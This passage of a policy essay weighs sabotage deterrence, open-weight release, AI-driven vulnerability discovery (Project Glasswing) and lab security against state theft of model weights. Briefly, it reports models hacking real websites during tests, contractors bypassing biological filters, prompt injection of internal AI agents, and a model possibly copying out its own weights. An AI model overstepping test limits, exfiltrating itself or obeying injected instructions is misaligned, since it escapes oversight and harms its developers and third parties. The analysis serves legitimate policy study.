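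Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing. A state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well carry on and hope to win. Suppose that, relative to giving up, winning is worth 100 and having the programme destroyed is worth −5. A state that maximises expected value will then race unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of succeeding. If successful sabotage also leads to a wider war, which lowers the −5 to −100, that threshold falls to 50%. Cautious leaders would give up at lower odds of sabotage, but the example shows why MIRI's essay predicts that threats to stop a project will grow into threats to punish a country.

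Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing despite it. That state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose slower, less alarming methods. If it ignores repeated warnings, the other states learn what it intends. These effects would give the others some time, but that is much less than the mutual restraint the theory predicts.

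### The risk of war

Both sides of this debate cite the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as proof that vague threats deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite a version of it, from the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may well deter attacks on data centres too, and MAIM would then do little to restrain the United States, the current leader.

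If China did dare, the danger would be a war neither side wanted. Rehman and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories and prone to misread what it saw. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would deliberately light one, but each can pressure the other by making an accident more likely.

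Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or two such cases for every three in which the threat works. Both results follow from the same guesses by one analyst, so anyone who accepts the 25% figure also has to accept the 17%.

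Hendrycks and Khoja say the critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make the sabotage less chaotic. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence arrives suddenly and gives its owner total dominance. But Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

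He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would disperse, conceal and harden data centres in case either broke the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry harder to cripple. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want data centres to stay vulnerable, and to be built in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A government deciding where to build cannot follow both sets of advice.

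### Spying, stealing and destroying

The same conflict arises over computer security. The SL5 Task Force wants to keep out the most capable states, but MAIM works only if those states can get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject security strong enough to stop a superpower and concentrate on keeping weights from terrorists and criminals. Delaney likewise advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue SL5 because, as Katzke and Futerman also argued, security that keeps spies out may provoke a physical attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it had no hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

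A laboratory that foreign spies can inspect is also vulnerable to theft. To judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, a spy needs the rival's test results, research plans and perhaps access to its training systems, which is much of what a thief needs. Other groups with skills comparable to those of the two superpowers could use the same security gaps.

A state that can steal a model's weights has less reason to destroy the project. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to, and could use it to stay competitive. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, called such theft arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Narrowing the gap might calm a government that would otherwise attack. But theft leaves both states with the dangerous system, and either could lose control of it, whereas destroying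 the project would have left neither with it.

Theft may not produce a balance either. Even with the same model, China might lack the chips to compete. Or a state might steal the weights and then sabotage the original, which would put it ahead. A victim that discovers spies in its network cannot tell whether they came to watch, copy or destroy, and may respond as if the worst were true.

### Whether any government has adopted the idea

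There is little public sign that any government has adopted a strategy of deterring rivals by threatening sabotage. The Center for AI Safety promotes the strategy to American policymakers, but Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

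Trump's statements fit that description. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to Trump, contrasts this with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an open bid for monopoly invites sabotage. The opinion piece also cites a November 2025 executive order that compared the urgency of the country's AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project.

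Governments may have taken the first two steps without announcing them, since intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare attacks in secret. The lack of announcements is stronger evidence that deterrence is not in place, because a secret ability to sabotage cannot deter a government that does not know about it. The new dialogue between the United States and China would be an obvious place for each to explain what it would not tolerate.

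### People the threat cannot reach

Deterrence works on governments that have large, visible projects to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it will not stop terrorists and other rogue actors, so they rely on keeping chips and model weights away from such groups. A criminal group running a stolen model on sixteen chips has no large data centre to threaten, and its victims may not know which country it is in. Deterrence is also less reliable against private companies. They make many of the decisions about American AI, so a threat against the United States restrains them only if Washington is willing and able to make them stop.

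Sabotage also comes too late once someone has copied or published the weights. Bombing the laboratory that trained a model does nothing to the copies elsewhere, and it may stop the work of the people best placed to study what those copies can do. Governments can still hunt for the people who hold copies, but if they miss some, they can only protect the people and systems that those holders might attack.

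## The case for open release and stronger public defences

Some people would put public defences first rather than treat them as a last resort. They expect powerful AI to spread whatever governments and developers do, so they think safety has to depend mainly on society's ability to withstand misuse.

Their main reason is falling costs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed ability. She points out that the best model costs more each year, but any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper once somebody has achieved it. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. If better methods cut costs fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, the same ability would cost about $76,000 five years later, even without cheaper chips. If costs halve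 every eight months, it would cost about $430,000. Export controls may keep a rival from building a giant cluster, but no government can watch everyone with a few hundred thousand dollars to spend on computing.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium.

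### Open weights, normal technology and d/acc

Advocates of open-weight models think their spread is good in itself. Anyone can study a published model, adapt it and run it without sending private data to its developer. Customers can leave a company that raises its prices, and a few companies no longer decide who may use the technology. Eric Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that people will use open models anyway, so they need some from developers they can trust, and that the most capable ones currently come from Chinese laboratories. He also cites a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argue that restricting open weights would harm American innovation, though at least Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it would sell chips to many of the people who run such models.

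The argument that open release allows public scrutiny is weaker for AI models than for ordinary open-source software, because nobody can read billions of weights line by line as a programmer reads source code. Publishing the weights lets more people examine a model but does not ensure that they will find its flaws. Rescorla warns that a developer could train a model to write insecure code only for particular organisations, and that users would find this hard to detect.

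Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their case less on the merits of openness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They want the main defences against misuse to be placed where the harm occurs. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters, web browsers and banks have more information about what happens next, so they are better placed to stop a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that confining powerful models to a few organisations makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of them affects everybody.

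*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made an academic case for this kind of work. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability at a given level of spread. Against cyberattacks, that could mean prosecuting attackers, fixing software or keeping backups so that a hospital can recover, none of which requires control over who has the model.

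Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for defensive accelerationism. He would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and he prefers those that work without an authority deciding who the good people are. His examples include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, and software that engineers have mathematically proved correct. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. In 2025 he proposed having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two as a fallback. This is much more centralised than the defences he favours, and it suggests that he doubts they will always be ready in time.

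### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time defenders have the "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. If experts foresee it F months before frontier models have it, and freely available models match it L months after, the buffer is F + L months. A defence that takes longer than that to build and install will not be ready in time.

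For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put L at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. With a lag of six months and no warning, a defence that takes a year is six months late. A forecast six months ahead would close that gap, and so would delaying open release by another six months. Toner supports both. She accepts companies keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she wants them to keep testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. But she rejects trying to permanently stop an ability from spreading.

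She acknowledges that several new dangers might arrive within a couple of years, or that somebody might discover a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before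 attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as claimed. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and they had patched 75, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

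The backlog then grew. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws, and that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a hostile review from a security company, found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That number had risen by 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws.

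The 217 fixes cover 0.6% of all the possible flaws, but most of those flaws had never been reported to a maintainer. The fixes cover 4% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 patched out of the same 5,087, or 12%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though Anthropic had warned in May that it probably misses fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Even by the higher count, about seven in eight disclosed flaws had no confirmed fix.

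Human checking is the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic therefore began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine.

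VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it infers that the company exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also have used few of these flaws if defenders had patched them in time, and the count doesn't cover the thousands of flaws still unpublished.

People fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's publicly available models patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A head start therefore gives the most help to organisations with paid engineers and the least to the volunteer projects they also depend on.

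### How long the head start lasted

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By May, AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found them well above its earlier trend. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* describes the two models' abilities as comparable. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

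An open-weight model partly caught up sooner than that. In July, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts after testers gave it a foothold in the network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it significantly below the newest frontier models, but on this one test, an open-weight model succeeded about four months after the first closed model did. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare".

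The shorter window has changed how researchers handle the flaws they find. They normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, assuming nobody else will find it in that time. Anthropic no longer believes this and will allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's research team will move to 30 days a year later.

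If attackers have a 20% chance each month of finding a given flaw, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three months. Shortening the disclosure deadline from three months to one helps if it makes the software maker patch sooner, but otherwise publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

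### Restricted AI as a defender

Glasswing is an early trial of a broader proposal to use restricted AI systems to protect people from unrestricted ones. Restricted systems could find flaws before attackers do, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and watch networks and bank transfers for signs of an attack. A bank that partners with Anthropic has already used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The trusted superintelligent agent that Bengio and colleagues reluctantly consider would be the extreme case of this proposal.

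The proposal assumes that the defending system is stronger than the attacking one, or at least starts earlier. How much stronger it must be depends on whether the two systems find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender's model finds 90, which engineers fix, and the attacker's weaker model has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. If the two models' successes are independent, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. But if both models find the easy flaws first, engineers will already have fixed every flaw the attacker could find.

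The evidence suggests that separate searches find many of the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, and the company says that another model is increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. This overlap helps defenders who patch quickly, but it puts slower ones at risk.

Defenders also know what their software is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model old source code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was meant to obey. Working from the code alone, the model found 11 with its best method. When the researchers told it the rules, it found 20 with that method and all 21 with another. This help was unrealistically precise, because the researchers supplied the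 exact rule that each bug broke, whereas a real developer would have to write down hundreds of rules. Still, an outsider would have to work out the rules from the code.

In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of the difference, since the later models recognised many of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

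The most capable models have also kept improving since April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested without their safeguards against cyber misuse, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Defenders with access to the newest models should therefore stay ahead of attackers who rely on open ones, but most defenders lack that access. Glasswing reaches about 200 organisations, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools.

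Restrictions can also hinder defenders. A model that refuses to write attack code cannot show that a flaw is exploitable, so Anthropic switches off some safeguards for security professionals after checking their identity and purpose. Attackers who use an open model don't have to pass this check, and an impostor who passes it gets access to the stronger model.

### Patching software and stopping pathogens

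This strategy is best suited to software, because one engineer's patch can protect millions of machines with almost no extra work. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that a program has a finite number of defects, so defenders with good enough tools will eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may eventually happen, but thinks attackers have the advantage for now, since they have similar tools and can attack before a patch reaches users. He adds that Mozilla's experience is a poor guide to how everyone else will fare, because it had early access to Mythos Preview.

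He sees more promise in using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. Developers used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a large program, to such a language in less than two weeks. It is uncertain whether the result is safer, because nobody can carefully review that much new code so quickly. He thinks governments should begin with hospitals, power, water and transport, and with widely used open-source software, where money for security is scarcest.

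For weapons that need physical materials, how much AI helps depends on what the attacker lacks. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear bomb from published literature. They could not have built it without material that is very hard to get, so better advice would hardly have helped them. Many ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are easier to buy, and the difficult part is laboratory technique, which a model might teach. Rescorla therefore wants defences in the physical world, such as restricting ingredients and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

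Screening orders for synthetic DNA is cheap, and restricted AI could improve it. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins got past some screening software, and that after an update the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But screening protects the public only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

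If an engineered pathogen gets out, defending against it takes far longer than patching software. Companies produced the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, a record, but making enough for the world took much longer. An outbreak that began with 100 infections and doubled every week would reach eight billion in about 26 weeks if nothing slowed it. Real epidemics do slow, but a vaccine designed after the outbreak began would still come too late for many people.

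Much of the work therefore has to be done in advance. Toner suggests stockpiling masks, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. All of this costs money even if no attack comes. Four to seven months is too short to build a national stockpile or fit air filters in every school, though it may be long enough to patch a browser. She thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

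The comparison with normal technology is also least reassuring here, because societies learned to live with fraud and hacking through many survivable failures, and they might not get to learn from a first engineered pandemic in the same way. Toner leaves the danger of AI systems escaping human control out of her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

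### A release that nobody can undo

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can never take them back once they are published. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI describes the growing cyber abilities of open models as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

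Advocates of openness reply that secrecy mostly delays honest users. Rescorla points out that capable open models are already widely available and that criminals will get them regardless of the law, so a ban would mainly affect businesses that obey it. Small security teams would also lose tools that their attackers would still have.

This reply is right for abilities that are already public. For a new ability, it works only if attackers can get the model in some way that honest users cannot. If another company publishes an equally good model six months later, criminals and honest users both get it that day, after the same wait. A small criminal group usually has no faster way to get the model, so a delay does keep it from people whom threats of sabotage cannot deter, and gives everyone else time to patch. An intelligence agency may have a faster way, and if it can copy the weights on the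 day training ends, the only buffer against it is whatever warning the forecasters gave.

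## Can model weights be kept from a determined government?

Each of the five strategies depends in some way on whether an intelligence agency could copy a frontier model soon after training ends. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no such case seems to have come to light in the year since. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to Chinese state hackers. But the Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, noted that the newspaper had no evidence that such hackers had stolen either company's models.

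### Leaks and unauthorised use

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. These leaks show that a contract does little to protect weights once outsiders hold them. But neither involved a break-in, so they provide almost no evidence of how well a company can guard the copies on its own machines.

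Other outsiders have used a restricted model without holding its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 and was able to contain it within 90 minutes because the model was still on machines it controlled.

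The contractors could still have kept the model's answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) would worry more about distillation, which is training another model on such answers, than about anything else they might have done with their access.

### Why the lack of public cases proves little

An intelligence agency that stole a frontier model would have good reason to use it in secret, and the developer might never notice the copying. Anthropic found out about the contractors from an outside tip. Its models also had unintended internet access during some tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to thezvi, the company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A spy would try harder to hide than the contractors or the models did.

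A company that notices a break-in may not tell anyone outside it. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* summarises a New York Times account of a hacker who got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI, and the public learned of it more than a year later. The company kept quiet because the forum held no customer data. The hacker did not reach its other systems, so no weights were stolen. But a company could give the same reason for hiding a theft of weights, since they are not customer data either.

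Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen a frontier model. If the developer had a 50% chance of noticing a theft, and a theft it noticed had a 40% chance of becoming public, the public would hear of only one theft in five. The lack of any public case should then lower this person's estimate of the chance of a theft from 50% to just 44%. If the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, the estimate should fall to 9%. RAND's experts say most top-level state attacks stay secret, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

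Chinese companies' AI products have stayed months behind the best American models, which is some indirect evidence that no stolen model has reached those companies. If they had been able to run the best American models, one might expect their own products to be about as good. The lag is much weaker evidence against a theft by an agency that kept the model for its own spies and code-breakers.

### The December 2026 ratings

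The record of thefts proves little, so assessments of the defences are more useful. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and industrial spies. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify this.

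Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied the companies' security, said much the same under her own name: they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. Neuberger thought the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

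Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state attackers would take more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required companies and government to work together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development.

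A company that lacks one SL3 measure falls short of SL3 even if it has several from SL4, and the press accounts do not identify which measures are missing. The ratings compare a company's defences with a list of measures and do not show what would happen in an attack. RAND's own experts disagreed about how much the SL3 measures would achieve against a state.

OpenAI's history shows that a company can take many precautions and still get a middling rating. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of an earlier Financial Times story, reports that by July 2025 OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked any internet connection that hadn't been specifically approved. While developing its o1 model, it told staff to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Yet Rosen lists isolated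 systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access among the changes the companies need to make. Isolation is hardest for models that serve customers, because they have to exchange data with the outside world all day.

### What developers admit they cannot stop

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, explains that Anthropic's protections for model weights are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the standard needed to stop those attackers. This admission is better evidence than the December ratings, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness, though it has some interest in saying that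 its competitors are no better.

The definition of "sophisticated insider" that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 is broader than the phrase suggests. It includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. A foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit these employees, so a state might not need to exploit unknown software flaws to steal the weights.

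Anthropic lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data and hourly identity checks for staff with special privileges. It attached reservations to six of them but redacted the reservations and did not indicate which six. Hiding this from attackers is sensible, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data covers every machine that holds a copy of the weights.

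These limits date from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By August 2026 the company had far more capable models but still excluded the same kinds of attacker. One of these models, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi thinks it would be "extremely bad" if Model 2 were stolen and objects that Anthropic still treats states as out of scope.

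Other developers have disclosed less about their defences:

- **Google DeepMind** uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The version of September 2025 recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It does not state which level Google has reached.
- **Meta**, in its framework of February 2025, promises to restrict access to its most dangerous models and to protect them from theft. For models it rates as a critical risk, it promises this only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.
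- **xAI**, in a framework of August 2025, claims security good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

None of these three companies claims in its framework that it can keep out a leading intelligence agency. The frameworks predate the strongest current models, so the companies may have improved their security since. But if they had a defence that worked, they would have an obvious reason to advertise it.

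At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and an account of their defences. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, quotes Khanna's warning that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Khanna also thought theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately comment.

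His request for data on attempted thefts is useful because failed attempts are informative. A company that has caught forty states or gangs trying to steal its weights is in a different position from one that has caught none, although the second company may detect fewer of the attempts made against it.

### AI as burglar and locksmith

The AI skills that help people break into laboratories can also help laboratories defend themselves. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains that general improvements in programming and reasoning made Mythos Preview better at both fixing software flaws and exploiting them, although Anthropic did not specifically train it to find them.

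AI seems to help weaker attackers most. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The people in its cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. A leading intelligence agency already has skilled hackers and its own stock of software flaws that aren't publicly known, so AI probably adds less to its abilities, though it may let the agency attack many more targets at once.

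This matters for the ratings because RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop. If criminals acquire the skills of a state, a company can fall from SL3 to SL2 without changing anything. The earlier example gave an attacker a 30% chance of getting through any one layer of defence. If AI doubles that to 60%, the chance of getting through two independent layers rises from 9% to 36%, and through four layers from 0.8% to 13%, but the chance of getting through eight is still under 2%. Extra layers therefore become more valuable as attackers improve, and the laboratories are at the level where RAND asks for only two.

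Defenders can use AI to bring the 60% back down, and a developer is well placed to do so because it has its newest model before anyone else. But the developer cannot patch a chip maker's firmware or a cloud company's software by itself, and better code does not prevent bribery.

AI systems are also becoming insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as widely used within the company, including for training models and for security, sometimes with no human operator. A spy who could trick such a system with hidden instructions might gain an accomplice without recruiting anyone. A model might also copy out its own weights without outside help, and thezvi is not convinced Anthropic can reliably prevent this in future.

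Advances in mathematics may also weaken encryption. In early December, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, though they said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state that has recorded weights passing between data centres may one day be able to decrypt them. By then the model may be years out of date, so this method is more useful for stealing diplomatic secrets than for catching up in AI. The more urgent danger is that a spy could steal a model that can break current encryption.

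### More sites, and fewer other ways to copy

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to stop, partly because AI is getting better at attack and partly because the company keeps adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies. If each site that holds the weights has an independent 2% chance a year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10% with five sites and 33% with twenty. The sites are not really independent, because they share software and administrators. A flaw in the shared software could expose all of them at once, but a fix would also protect them all.

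A developer can limit the risk that a government steals its best model's weights by keeping them at only a few sites, though it then has less computing power for customers and research.

The other reason is that companies are closing off easier ways to get at a model's abilities. They check customers' identities more strictly, keep usage records for longer and disguise the model's reasoning to hinder distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic accepts that each of these measures makes theft more attractive. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a rival, which can get 60 of that by distillation. Stealing the weights would add only 40, which doesn't justify the theft if the rival values the effort and political risk at 50. If better defences reduce the value of distillation to 30, theft would add 70 and become worthwhile.

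Developers still have reason to prevent distillation, because many companies can copy a model's answers but few can steal weights from a well-guarded data centre. But a developer that blocks copying without improving its security may lead some copiers to steal the weights or buy stolen ones. The effect is strongest for a model like Model 2, which outsiders cannot use at all. They have no answers to distil, so they can copy it directly only by stealing it.

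### What each side makes of the evidence

People who put security first think money and effort could close the gap. The laboratories have been improving, the measures they lack are known, and Neuberger thinks the law should require them to do more. Rosen wants the government to provide classified threat assessments and expert staff, because a company cannot prepare for methods that only spies know about. This view is convincing up to SL4, but nobody has yet shown that a company can run a frontier laboratory at SL5, which the SL5 Task Force treats as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

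A theft would erode a developer's lead, but precautions against theft might too. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimated, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up roughly 15% to 23% of it. If a theft would wipe out the company's whole lead, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about 15 to 23 percentage points. Outsiders cannot check whether it does.

A stolen model also goes out of date. If developers replace their best models every six months, a thief who wants to keep up for two years has to steal four times. If each theft has a 20% chance of being detected, the victim has a 59% chance of catching at least one. This gives some support to the view that a lead can survive espionage, but less if the thief keeps access after the first break-in, as state hackers often do, or if the first stolen model is good enough to speed up the thief's own research.

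Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want laboratories to keep out criminals and terrorists but not superpowers, and the SL3 rating should roughly suit them. But their arrangement depends on a stable gap between what criminals and states can do, and AI appears to be narrowing that gap.

Supporters of common limits conclude that if engineers can't keep the most capable states out, diplomats should try to give those states less reason to break in. Those who rely on public defences can worry less about theft by a state than about a public release, since an agency would probably keep the model to itself and small criminal groups would still have to wait. But they would then depend on how well the agency guards its copy, which might be easier to steal than the original laboratory's.

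### Tests and disclosures that would help

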